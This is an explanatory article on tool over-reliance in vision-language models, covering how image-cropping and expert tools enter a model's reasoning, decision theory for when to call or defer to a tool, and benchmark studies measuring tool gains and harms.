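# Tool over-reliance in multimodal models: when external tools displace a model's own perception

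## How vision models use tools, and what over-reliance means

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Many recent VLMs can also call tools, such as a crop-and-zoom function that returns part of the image enlarged, a text reader, an object detector, or a short program the model writes itself. These tools can make up for weaknesses in how VLMs process images, but a model may also call a tool for something it could already see, or accept a tool's wrong output when its own reading of the image was right. Tool over-reliance refers to failures like these, which resemble what psychologists call automation bias in people.

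### From pixels to tokens

Most VLMs have three parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models from Alibaba, lists a vision encoder, a small "merger" network and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch. The merger compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token, which has the same format as the vectors the language model uses for pieces of words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes these tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, the previous generation, as entering the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". Without a tool, the model can't use any detail of the image that the encoder failed to pass on.

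The area of an image that one token covers varies from model to model. Qwen2.5-VL uses patches 14 pixels wide and turns each group of four into one token, according to its *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), so an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. For the same image, the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025) give 784 tokens for Qwen3-VL. Google's Gemma 3 starts from 4,096 patches, as Qwen2.5-VL does, but averages them down to 256 tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Each Gemma 3 token therefore covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, and a line of small print inside it shares one vector with everything else in the square.

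Resizing an image loses more detail. Wu and Xie (2023) pointed out in *V\** that vision encoders often learn from images only 224 or 336 pixels wide, and that developers often shrink larger photographs to fit. They added that the models of the time were poor at recognising which details were missing. Newer models accept larger images, but their context space is still limited. To let a model inspect many crops in a row, Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) cut the maximum size of each image in *Mini-o3* from about 12 million pixels to 2 million. This made room for more crops, but the model's first view of the image was less detailed.

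### The tool-use loop

An example in *Thyme* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows what a tool call adds. The model has to identify the street named on a sign near the bottom of a large photograph, choosing from four spellings of "Michigan", three of them wrong. It writes in its reasoning that the sign is small and distant, then writes a few lines of Python to cut out a region 300 pixels wide and 100 high and double its size. A sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, executes the program and returns the enlarged picture. The model reads "N MICHIGAN AV 100 E" from it and picks the right spelling.

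This can help because it represents the region with more tokens. At Qwen2.5-VL's rate of one token per 28 by 28 pixels, that region fills about 38 tokens at full size. Shrinking the photograph to a quarter of its width and height leaves only two or three. Doubling the crop's width and height instead gives the region about 150.

Lai and colleagues describe the general procedure as a loop of thought, action and observation. The thought is reasoning text. The action is either a final answer or a request for a crop, which gives the coordinates of a box and names the image to cut from, either the original or an earlier crop. The observation is the returned result, which the system appends to the context before the next thought. The loop ends with an answer, or when the model runs out of turns or context. The full record of one such attempt is a trajectory. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in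 *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, write the loop compactly. For an image $I$ and a question $Q$, the model with policy $\pi$ produces a call $T_i$ at step $i$, the tool $E$ returns an observation $O_i$, and after $n$ steps the model gives its answer $Y$:

$$T_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I, Q, T_{<i}, O_{<i}), \qquad O_i = E(I, T_i), \qquad Y = f_\pi(I, Q, T_{1:n}, O_{1:n})$$

The last expression matters most for over-reliance because the original image $I$ is still among the model's inputs when it answers, along with every tool call and result. The model can therefore answer from either the image or the tool results and disregard the other, and nothing in the loop prevents this.

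### Image tools and expert tools

An image tool returns pixels that the model must look at and interpret itself. An expert tool returns another system's judgement or measurement, such as a label, a transcription or a distance. A crop may show the wrong part of the scene, but what it shows is really there, whereas a detector that labels an object "pillow" may have misidentified it.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools*, trained models with both kinds of tool. Their zoom tool returns a crop, while their detector returns the image with boxes drawn on it, plus the boxes' coordinates. Their depth estimator also returns a picture, but it belongs with the expert tools because the picture's colours encode distances that another neural network has estimated. Models that write code can switch freely between the two kinds. In *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues,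 2025), the model's code may return an edited image in one call and a numerical measurement in the next.

### A short history

Early systems left all visual perception to outside modules. In VisProg and ViperGPT, both published at conferences in 2023, a language model wrote a program that called detectors and other vision models, and the program's output became the answer. Over-reliance as defined here could hardly arise in these systems, because the language model had no perception of its own for a tool to displace. Wu and Xie criticised text-based systems like these because translating an image into words loses or distorts information, and because one module's mistake carries through to the end. In their alternative, SEAL, the model first processed the whole image. If that was insufficient, the model listed the objects it still needed, and a search component located them and added crops.

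In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which could crop, zoom and rotate images while reasoning, without passing them to a separate specialised model. The announcement, *Thinking with images* (2025), gave the approach its usual name. It listed "redundant or unnecessary tool calls" among the limitations and warned that a model could misread an image even when its tool calls were sound. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT.

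Open models followed quickly, and most of the research on over-reliance uses them:

- DeepEyes, from Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, chooses after each stretch of reasoning whether to answer or to crop, and acquired this behaviour through reinforcement learning alone.
- *Pixel Reasoner* (2025) added a "curiosity" bonus for visual operations during training, because they at first worked less well than reasoning in text.
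- Thyme writes code that can crop, rotate, sharpen contrast or calculate.
- Mini-o3 trained with at most six turns per question but can continue for dozens when a target is hard to find.
- DeepEyesV2 combines code with web search.
- Qwen3-VL is a general-purpose family, whose 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions Wang and colleagues tested with a crop tool.

The first five models all start from the same 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among five unrelated models. All six are small compared with current commercial systems. Researchers use them partly because they can inspect and rerun them. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives that as a reason for choosing Thyme and DeepEyesV2.

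### Three faults and their opposite

Suppose a driver photographs a parking sign and asks a VLM when paid parking ends. The sign says 8 pm, and the model has a text reader available.

In an *unneeded call*, the sign is large and sharp, and the model runs the text reader even though it would have answered "8 pm" without it. The answer is still right, but the call takes extra time and computation and adds another chance for error.

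*Deference* to a wrong result occurs if glare makes the text reader return "6 pm" and the model gives that answer even though its own view of the sign supported 8. Researchers who study human operators call this a commission error, which means giving up a correct answer because an aid supplied a wrong one. Deference is not a fault in itself. If the sign had been blurry to the model but clear to the text reader, adopting the text reader's result would have been sensible.

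In *displacement*, which goes further than deference, the model uses the tool's result instead of looking at the image, so it doesn't weigh the tool's reading against its own. It answers "8 pm" when the reader returns 8 and "6 pm" when the reader returns 6. If the reader returns nothing, the model reports that the sign is illegible, although it reads the same sign correctly without a tool. A single wrong answer of "6 pm" fits deference and displacement equally well. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary what the tool returns and compare the model's behaviour with its answers when it has no tool.

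The opposite fault is under-reliance, and it takes two forms. If the sign is at the far end of the street, the model may guess "6 pm" without zooming in. Or it may zoom in, receive a crop that plainly shows an 8, and still answer "6 pm".

Published trajectories contain examples of most of these. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a street-food picture. It wrote code that reloaded and displayed the original image without cropping or enlarging it, while a model with no tools answered correctly at the first attempt. In one failure that Zhou and colleagues show, the detector labelled a mattress as a pillow and the model answered wrongly, although it could solve the problem on its own. In another, the depth estimator returned a correct map, but the model didn't use it in its reasoning and answered wrongly.

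Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which Thyme skipped a tool call. It was asked which machine had the highest occupancy rate in a bar chart within a high-resolution image, and it answered telehandlers without cropping the image. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the missing crop. But Thyme had written 72.2% for telehandlers and 78.8% for excavators in its reasoning, so at least part of the error was in comparing those two numbers. Single trajectories are often ambiguous in this way, so the stronger studies compare many questions under controlled conditions.

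### The benchmarks

Four test sets recur in this research, and all of them focus on small details in large images. Wu and Xie built V* to test whether models can find objects that are easily missed in a single pass over the image. Its questions are about an object's attributes, such as colour, or the relative positions of two objects. The best systems have little room left to improve on V*. OpenAI reported a score of 95.7% for its tool-using models in 2025.

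HR-Bench has 4K and 8K versions, named for their image resolution, and separates questions about one object from questions that involve several. Questions about several objects are much harder. On the 4K version, Zheng and colleagues report that DeepEyes scores 91.3% on single-object questions and 59.0% on multi-object questions.

Lai and colleagues made VisualProbe because they found targets in the older sets too easy to locate. It has 500 test questions at three levels of difficulty, with small targets and many distracting objects. On the hard level, Qwen2.5-VL scored 23.9% and Mini-o3 scored 48.0%. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), a model trained with Mini-o3's recipe reached 56.6%, which still leaves room for improvement.

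MME-RealWorld-Lite is broader, covering text, satellite images, diagrams and tables, surveillance footage and driving scenes. *LogT* (2026) uses it to check whether skills learned in visual search carry over to other tasks.

### Why tool-free accuracy is only a working measure

A model's own perception is its ability to answer questions from the original image without tools. Researchers estimate it by removing the tools and counting the model's correct answers. This is the most practical measure available, but it can overestimate or underestimate that ability.

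The tool-free score can be too low because the test puts the model in an unfamiliar position. Guo and colleagues suppressed tools with a prompt that forbade code, and they describe the result as a diagnostic outside the conditions the model was trained for. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, add that a model that almost always calls a tool gets little practice at answering directly, so its tool-free score can understate what it can extract from the whole image. The score can also be too high, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and the wording of some questions reveals the answer. When Zhao and colleagues generated new training questions, they discarded any that a model could answer without seeing the picture.

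The measured effect of tools also depends on the set-up. Guo and colleagues measured Thyme on V* at 83.8% without tools and 82.7% with them, a drop of about one point. Wang and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and got 80.2% without tools and 83.2% with them, a gain of three points. Random variation between runs adds to the uncertainty, and Lai and colleagues found it large enough that they averaged 32 attempts at each V* question.

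A model's own perception can also change during training. Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training and tested the model without its tools as training progressed. Its score on V* in these tests rose from 71.9% to 83.3% while it was learning to crop. A fair estimate of what a tool contributes therefore has to compare the same trained model with and without the tool. Comparing the trained model with the one it started from would count improvements in the model's own perception as part of the tool's contribution.

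## When relying on a tool is the right choice

A model with a tool has to decide whether a call is likely to be worth making and, if the result conflicts with its own view of the image, which to trust. Unneeded calls are mistakes in the first decision, and misplaced trust is a mistake in the second. Each decision has its own theory.

### Whether to call

Decision theorists measure the worth of evidence by its value of information, an idea that Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, trace to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. For a tool call, it is the chance of a correct final answer if the system makes the call, minus the chance if it skips the call. Subtracting a cost $c$ gives the net value:

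$$V = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{call}) - \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{skip}) - c$$

If the model in the parking sign example is right nine times in ten with the text reader and six times in ten without it, the call is worth 0.3 before costs. The cost must be in the same unit, so if the operator would give up one percentage point of accuracy to save a call, $c$ is 0.01 and the net value is 0.29. If the sign is large and sharp, both probabilities are close to 1, so the call adds almost nothing except its cost and is unneeded. Because both probabilities refer to the final answer, a crop that doesn't answer the question can still have value if it leads to a better crop.

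A single trajectory isn't enough to measure this value. If the model calls the text reader and correctly answers "8 pm", the record doesn't show what it would have answered without the call. Liu and colleagues point out that each run either includes the call or omits it, so ToolGate, their controller for approving or blocking calls, has to learn from an approximation. To observe both outcomes, a researcher must return to the same point and continue with and without the call, preferably many times each, since each run yields only one right or wrong answer.

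In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran each question in a set of text-only tasks twice, once with the tool forbidden and once with it required. A model has a *need* for the tool if its unaided answer falls below an acceptable standard, and the tool's *utility* is the score with the tool minus the score without it. Need limits utility, because a tool can't improve a perfect answer. When GPT-OSS-120B had to describe 500 people, places and other entities, web search improved 44% of the answers that had scored low or middling without it, but worsened 32% of those that had scored high. The contrast is partly due to high scores having little room to rise.

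Averages can hide these opposing effects. On the same task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it always searched, but picking the better result for each question would have given 0.94, with searches on only 39% of questions. No working system is likely to reach 0.94, because that requires knowing both results in advance, and picking the higher of two scores that vary by chance also inflates the total.

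Evidence from a tool can make a model's answers worse if the model always defers to it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, which holds that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility under conditions the paper sets out. The intuition is that the agent can always ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can have negative value for decision-makers who work with a range of probabilities and have to act on what they learn. Similarly, a model that is right 90% of the time but always copies a tool that is right 80% of the time loses ten percentage points of accuracy, even if the call is free.

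### Calling only when necessary

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) defend a stricter standard in *Position: Agent Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary*. Their framework, the Theory of Agent, separates tasks an agent can reliably complete by reasoning over its current context from those that require outside interaction. They call the dividing line the agent's knowledge boundary, and a tool call is *epistemically necessary* only when the task lies beyond it. The agent can't observe this boundary directly, so it estimates its chance of succeeding without tools and calls a tool when that chance falls below a threshold $\alpha$. The boundary differs between models, so an image crop that one VLM needs may be redundant for another. It also moves during a task as useful results accumulate in the context.

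This rule can conflict with the value of information because its threshold doesn't depend on how good the tool is. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8. A model with a 0.85 chance of reading a sign unaided would answer without a tool, even if a text reader that takes almost no time or compute could raise that chance to 0.99. With a 0.7 chance, it would call the text reader even if the result were likely to mislead it. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the Theory of Agent tests need and the value of information tests utility. Need is easier to estimate because it depends only on the model and the task, whereas utility also depends on what the tool will return. The small classifiers that Wu and colleagues trained on models' internal states generally predicted need better than the models' own reports did, but they didn't predict utility reliably.

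Wang, Qian and colleagues argue for restraint mainly because of how tools affect training. If only the final answer is rewarded, a model can rely on a dependable tool to get it right, so it gets little practice at solving the task itself and its own ability stagnates. *Agents Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary* (2026), a web page for the conference version, compares this to a student who takes every exam with the book open and is helpless without it. The argument is theoretical, and it can't hold for every kind of tool use. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training, the model's score without tools rose while it learned to crop. Cropping may be a special case, though, because the model still has to read each crop itself.

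The web page is also less critical than the title. According to the page, handing a task straight to a tool can be rational when internal reasoning takes more resources than a call, as it may for a small model that needs a long chain of thought. The page's objection is to models that develop this habit because training checked only their final answers. Taking resource use into account brings this position much closer to the value of information.

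### Which answer to trust

Once a result has arrived, the model has to weigh it. To keep the arithmetic simple, turn the parking question into a yes/no one: does the driver still have to pay at 7 pm? Let the model's own view be right with probability $p$ and the tool with probability $q$, and let their errors be independent. They can disagree in two ways. Either the model is right and the tool wrong, with probability $p(1-q)$, or the model is wrong and the tool right, with probability $(1-p)q$. The chance that the model's view is correct, given a disagreement, is the first case's share of the total:

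$$P(\text{own view correct} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time. If $p$ is 0.9, the formula gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69, so the model should keep its view. If $p$ is 0.6, the formula gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or 0.27, so the model should defer. For yes/no questions, the model should always go with whichever is more accurate, itself or the tool.

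Sensible deference still produces some commission errors. On 100 questions, the model with $p = 0.6$ disagrees with the tool 44 times. By deferring every time, it corrects 32 wrong answers and gives up 12 right ones. Those 12 might look like over-reliance if seen alone, but a model that never deferred would do much worse. A single commission error therefore can't establish that a model over-relies on its tool. A model over-relies when its policy is to defer in situations where its own answer is more likely to be right.

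With four answer options, the model and the tool can both be wrong and still disagree. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the three incorrect options, the model with $p = 0.6$ is right in 24% of disagreements, the tool in 65% and neither in 11%. Deferring to the tool is still the best choice, but another look at the image is now more likely to help.

### Confidence on the particular image

The values of $p$ and $q$ have to describe the image at hand. Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 signs correctly, with 97.5% accuracy on the 80 clear signs but only 60% on the 20 blurred ones. Its text reader is 80% accurate on both kinds. If the model compared only the overall averages, it would never defer and its accuracy would stay at 90%. Deferring only on the blurred signs would raise it to 94%.

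Research on "learning to defer", in which a classifier can pass cases to a human expert, arrives at the same principle. The optimal rule in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is to pass an input $x$ to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. Training the classifier alone and then comparing separate estimates of the two confidences can fail, as a toy example in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows. A classifier trained this way is trained to minimise its average error over all inputs, including those the expert would handle, at the expense of the ones it will keep.

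A model therefore needs to defer in the right cases as well as at the right rate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which concerns people who receive advice from AI, distinguishes between two sources of loss, which are following advice too often or too rarely and failing to tell good advice from bad. In the example above, a model that deferred on 20 signs chosen at random would defer as often as the best policy but score 88%, two points below a model that never deferred.

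Measuring either loss requires the model's answer from before it saw the tool's result. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that without a person's initial decision, a researcher can't distinguish reliance from an outcome that would have occurred anyway. Similarly, a VLM that answers "no" after its text reader returned "no" might have misread the sign the same way without the tool.

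### When both make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption, because glare or blur can make both a VLM and a text reader fail. Let $s$ be the probability that both are wrong. The model is then right and the tool wrong with probability $(1-q)-s$, and the reverse has probability $(1-p)-s$. These differ by $p-q$ whatever the value of $s$, so on yes/no questions the more accurate of the two remains the better choice. However, $s$ does affect how often they disagree and how likely they are to be right when they agree. The table compares independent errors with the greatest possible overlap, again for a tool that is right 80% of the time.

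| Model's own accuracy | Errors | Disagreements per 100 questions | Own view right when they disagree | Answer right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Independent | 26 | 69% | 97% |
| 90% | Greatest overlap | 10 | 100% | 89% |
| 60% | Independent | 44 | 27% | 86% |
| 60% | Greatest overlap | 20 | 0% | 75% |

Overlapping errors also limit what a second source can add. If both sources get a question wrong, even a perfect method of choosing between their answers can't produce the right one. In the second row, the tool adds nothing because it fails on every question the model gets wrong. Likewise, if a medical agent combines three imperfect tools that fail on the same scans, they provide little more evidence than one. Crops carry a similar risk because the same vision encoder processes both the full image and the enlarged region.

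### The case for and against deferring

Developers add specialist tools because these are often better at their narrow task than a general model. A specialist can also have information that the model lacks, such as the full-resolution file when the VLM received a shrunken copy. A model that dismisses a tool's output can therefore make avoidable errors. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined more than 32,000 cases in which text-only models worked on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. In 40 to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the interpreter's result, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. In all 16 pairings of four models with four datasets, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct result.

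Those percentages cover only wrong answers, so they leave out the cases where a model was right to reject the interpreter's output. Such cases occur because the interpreter runs code that the model wrote. If the model writes the wrong formula, the output will be wrong even though the interpreter ran the code correctly.

One argument against always deferring to a tool is that its average accuracy can hide failures on particular kinds of images. Suppose a text-reading tool is right on 95% of ordinary signs but only 35% of signs with glare. If a quarter of the signs have glare, the tool's average accuracy is 80%. Judging by that average, a model that is right on 60% of both kinds should always defer. But when the two disagree about a sign with glare, the model is right 74% of the time. Keeping its own reading of those signs would raise its accuracy from 80% to about 86%.

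The model has to notice when a tool can't handle an input, and an output of just "6 pm" gives no sign of that. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that common agent software blurs the line between observing something and generating it, so that a claim gains credibility just because it came from a tool. An expert tool's output is often another neural network's guess. The model should trust it as much as that network's accuracy on similar images warrants. If the model has no record of that accuracy, it can at least check the output against the picture.

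### Does using a tool count as seeing?

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* that calling external tools is no substitute for seeing. They say a VLM's encoder compresses the image before reasoning begins, keeping what is easy to put into words, such as a cat on a table, but losing geometry, such as whether two lines cross. Tools don't fix this, they argue, because the language model still does the critical reasoning "in a purely textual manner".

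The comparison suits expert tools, which give the model a finished word or number. It suits crops less well, because a crop passes through the model's own vision encoder, just as the original image did. Gao and colleagues partly allow for this by classing DeepEyes and Mini-o3 as systems with several rounds of perception. They still object that the encoder stays the same whatever the question. This does limit crops, which can't reveal a distinction the encoder can't make at any size.

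Experiments by Gao and colleagues give some support to both sides. They tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on images such as distorted characters, colour-blindness plates and words formed by the layout of a larger scene, and nearly all scored zero. Retraining only the vision encoder of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model raised its score on the hidden words from 0 to 86.7%, while retraining only the language model left it at 0, so the problem was in the encoder. But shrinking the images, which an image tool can do, also raised accuracy on the hidden words. The main comparison didn't include o3, Mini-o3 or DeepEyes, the tool-using models they criticise.

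People also act in order to see. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) borrows the term "epistemic action" from the cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio for actions that uncover information or make it easier to use, such as turning a Rubik's Cube to look at a hidden face. Cropping a photograph fits that description. A model that zooms in on a parking sign still has to read it, whereas one that copies "6 pm" from a text reader's output doesn't have to look at the sign. Displacement is therefore a greater danger with expert tools, such as text readers, than with image tools. An image tool can still cause a narrower form of displacement if the model looks only at the crop and misses something obvious in the full picture.

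## The same questions with and without tools

The simplest way to measure what a tool contributes is to ask a model the same questions with the tool and without it. The model gets each question right both ways, wrong both ways, right only with the tool (a tool gain) or right only without it (a tool harm). The more informative studies count the questions in each of these four groups as well as comparing total scores.

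### Two agents and a model trained without tools

Guo and colleagues tested Thyme and DeepEyesV2 on 15 benchmarks covering real-world photographs, text reading, charts and mathematics. They ran each agent as released, then again with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a third system, the Pure-Text Reasoner, which sees the image but reasons only in words. It started from the same 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL as the two agents. They trained it on 53,000 of DeepEyesV2's training examples, which a larger model had rewritten to remove the tool calls, and then used reinforcement learning on another 30,000. The comparison shows how well a model can do when trained on much the same material without tool calls, but it isn't a strict control because the rewriting and filtering changed the data.

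Forbidding tools raised DeepEyesV2's score on nine benchmarks and lowered it on six. The score fell most on TreeBench, a test of structured reasoning about natural scenes, dropping from 41.5% to 33.1%. On WeMath, a mathematics benchmark, it rose from 37.8% to 43.1%. The Pure-Text Reasoner beat the tool-using DeepEyesV2 on 12 of the 15 benchmarks.

Tools didn't reliably shorten the output either. DeepEyesV2 wrote an average of 445 tokens per question with tools and 413 without, but the effect varied by benchmark. On V\*, it wrote 354 tokens with tools and 56 without, and accuracy differed by less than two points. On the hard mathematics problems of MathVision, tools cut its output from 1,626 tokens to 904.

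Two systems can reach the same score by solving different questions, so Guo and colleagues also checked which questions each system solved. DeepEyesV2 answered about 17,300 questions correctly with tools available, and 93.2% of those were also solved by at least one of the two tool-free systems. The figure for Thyme was 96.0%. DeepEyesV2's overlap was 99.3% on OCRBench, a text-reading test, and smallest on MathVision, at 74.3%.

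Both headline figures understate how much the tools contributed. A question counts as solved without tools if either tool-free system solved it, which gives the tool-free side two chances. DeepEyesV2's own tool-free version alone solved about 85% of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools. Thyme's 96.0% is weak evidence about the effect of tools, because Thyme called one on only 804 of roughly 28,000 questions, so nearly all of its successes in the "tool-enabled" condition came without one.

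### Gains and harms that cancel out

DeepEyesV2 called a tool on almost every question, about 28,100 in all, which makes it the better test. Its results, compared with those of its own tool-free version, divide as follows:

| | Right without tools | Wrong without tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with tools** | 52.3% | 9.3% |
| **Wrong with tools** | 9.4% | 29.0% |

DeepEyesV2 answered 61.6% of the questions correctly with tools (the sum of the top row) and 61.7% without them (the sum of the left column). With tools, it gained roughly 2,600 correct answers and lost roughly 2,650. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, chance would typically shift accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, so a difference of a tenth of a point is no evidence that tools helped or hurt overall.

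On particular tasks, though, the gap between gains and harms was far too large to be due to chance. Gains outnumbered harms by 8.8% to 3.8% on ChartQA, which asks questions about charts, while harms outnumbered gains by 6.5% to 1.3% on OCRBench.

Thyme's 804 calls also had little net effect, with 4.5% gains and 4.0% harms. But on DynaMath, a mathematics benchmark, it had 16 gains and 3 harms in only 64 calls. If gains and harms were equally likely, at least 16 of the 19 changes would be gains about once in 450 times. On real-world photographs, Thyme had more harms than gains, about 16 versus 7 in 255 calls.

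### How much of the change is chance

Some gains and harms would appear even if the tool did nothing. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly each time. If it answers twice, there is a 25% chance that only the first answer is right and a 25% chance that only the second is. Randomness therefore produces equal numbers of gains and harms, as in DeepEyesV2's totals. A tool that helped on some questions and hurt on just as many would produce the same totals.

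When Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluations, benchmark scores moved by at most 1.3 points. The four-way count may be less stable than these totals, because answers that flip from right to wrong can cancel out answers that flip from wrong to right in the total score.

Thyme's results give a rough idea of how often answers flip between right and wrong. With tools forbidden, its answers flipped on 15.2% of mathematics questions, although it had called a tool on fewer than 1% of them. Thyme was also answering afresh and with a different prompt. A further experiment, in which Guo and colleagues reran Thyme after deleting its tool calls from the record but keeping the results, helps to separate these two effects. Thyme had made almost no calls on charts and mathematics, so there was almost nothing to delete, and almost all the differences in that rerun must come from answering again.

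| Task | Thyme: questions with a call | Thyme: outcome changed on rerun | Thyme: outcome changed with tools forbidden | DeepEyesV2: outcome changed with tools forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world photographs | 12% | 0.6% | 7.6% | 17.1% |
| Text reading | 13% | 1.0% | 4.1% | 9.3% |
| Charts | 0.2% | 3.7% | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| Mathematics | 0.8% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 23.2% |

If DeepEyesV2's results vary randomly about as much as Thyme's, chance explains nearly half of its changed outcomes on mathematics questions, under a quarter on questions about charts and very few on questions about photographs. That assumption may be wrong, since the two agents were trained differently.

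The prompt that forbids tools also lowers scores for reasons other than the loss of tools. It lowered Thyme's score on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, from 47.3% to 41.6%. This is a loss of more than 200 questions, but Thyme had called a tool on only 48. The same effect inflates the number of questions that count as solved only with tools. Thyme has about 680 of these, but it called a tool on only about 36 of them, so the other successes can't be due to tools.

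So the near-zero average effect for DeepEyesV2 is well supported, but the number of answers its tools actually corrected or spoiled is not known. It is probably well below the raw counts, especially in mathematics.

### What the calls contributed

Because a right or wrong answer doesn't show what happened inside a trajectory, Guo and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, read every trajectory that contained a tool call. It judged whether the returned result was new, whether it was correct and whether the agent used it properly. A call that passed all three tests counted as a genuine contribution, while one that repeated what the agent had already worked out counted as a redundant confirmation. People checked a random 40% of the labels and broadly agreed with the main categories.

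Redundant confirmation was the largest category of DeepEyesV2's tool calls on text reading (63.6%), charts (56.6%) and mathematics (47.7%). On real-world photographs, 63.7% of its calls failed or contributed nothing. Genuine contributions were most common in mathematics, at 40.4%. The judge was instructed that new information "should be rare", which may have lowered the rates of genuine contribution.

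Even when a tool call made a genuine contribution, such as a crop that showed something new and correct, the model often didn't need it to answer correctly. DeepEyesV2's tool-free version correctly answered 59.7% of the questions on which the judge had found a genuine contribution, and Thyme's answered 79.4%. The judge gave this label to more of Thyme's calls, including all 31 on V\* and 95% of those on OCRBench. Yet of the OCRBench questions where Thyme called a tool, only 0.3% were gains and 2.2% were harms.

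The labels also conflict with the scores. On TreeBench, DeepEyesV2 gained on 19.3% of questions, but the judge found a genuine contribution from the tools on only 3.2%. Unless the judge missed most of the useful tool results, something else produced at least five-sixths of those gains.

### Keeping only the call or only the result

One possibility is that the act of writing a call helps, whatever comes back. To test this, Guo and colleagues edited finished trajectories and had the agent answer again from the edited version. In one condition they kept the call and blanked out the result. In the other they kept the result and deleted the call. DeepEyesV2's scores on four benchmarks show different patterns:

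| Benchmark | Tools as normal | Call kept, result blank | Result kept, call deleted | Tools forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.1% | 87.1% | 80.2% | 83.3% |
| TreeBench | 41.5% | 39.0% | 34.1% | 33.1% |
| MathVerse | 52.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 48.6% |
| OCRBench | 81.4% | 80.5% | 82.8% | 86.6% |

On ChartQA and TreeBench, DeepEyesV2 kept most of its advantage over the tool-free version when the tool's result was blank. Writing code may help by making the model set out the relevant numbers and steps. The prompt that forbids tools may also hold the model back. On MathVerse, the advantage disappeared when the result was blank, which suggests that the model was using what its code computed. On OCRBench, DeepEyesV2 still did worse than the tool-free version when the result was blank, so bad results can't be the main cause. Something about answering through a tool call seems to make it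 worse at reading text.

Guo and colleagues conclude that DeepEyesV2's behaviour depends more on the call and Thyme's more on the result. The evidence for Thyme is thin. Its right and wrong answers matched the originals slightly more often when it kept the results (99.4% against 99.2% on real-world photographs), but most of its trajectories contained no call that could be edited. In a related finding on training, *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) reports that models given a text placeholder in place of each returned image did at least as well as models trained on the images.

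### Five attempts at every question

In *Beacon*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reduced the effect of chance by running every question five times without tools and five times with tools allowed. They classed a question as "text-easy" if the model got it right without tools at least four times out of five, and "text-hard" if it did so at most once, and left out the rest. Their first measure, mode adaptiveness, averages how often the model avoids tools on text-easy questions and how often it calls them on text-hard ones. A model that always calls tools scores 50%, as does one that never calls them.

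Their other two measures cover the effects of calls. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $H$ the hard ones and $E$ the easy ones. For attempt $i$ at question $x$, $u_{x,i}$ is 1 if the model used a tool and $c_{x,i}$ is 1 if its answer was correct:

$$\text{Tool-Gain} = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{x \in H}\sum_{i=1}^{5} u_{x,i}\,c_{x,i}, \qquad \text{Tool-Harm} = \frac{1}{5N}\sum_{x \in E}\sum_{i=1}^{5} u_{x,i}\,(1-c_{x,i})$$

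Tool-Gain is the share of all attempts in which the model used a tool and solved a hard question, and Tool-Harm is the share in which it used a tool and failed an easy one. The table shows averages over five benchmarks for the open models Thyme, DeepEyesV2, CodeV and Metis, and for Beacon, which the team trained to call tools more selectively.

| Model | Calls on easy questions | Calls on hard questions | Accuracy, tools allowed | Accuracy, tools forbidden | Tool-Gain | Tool-Harm |
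|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 7% | 4% | 47.6% | 46.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepEyesV2 | 99% | 100% | 45.7% | 44.9% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| CodeV | 22% | 15% | 47.2% | 46.9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Metis | 27% | 33% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Beacon | 77% | 95% | 53.5% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 6.2% |

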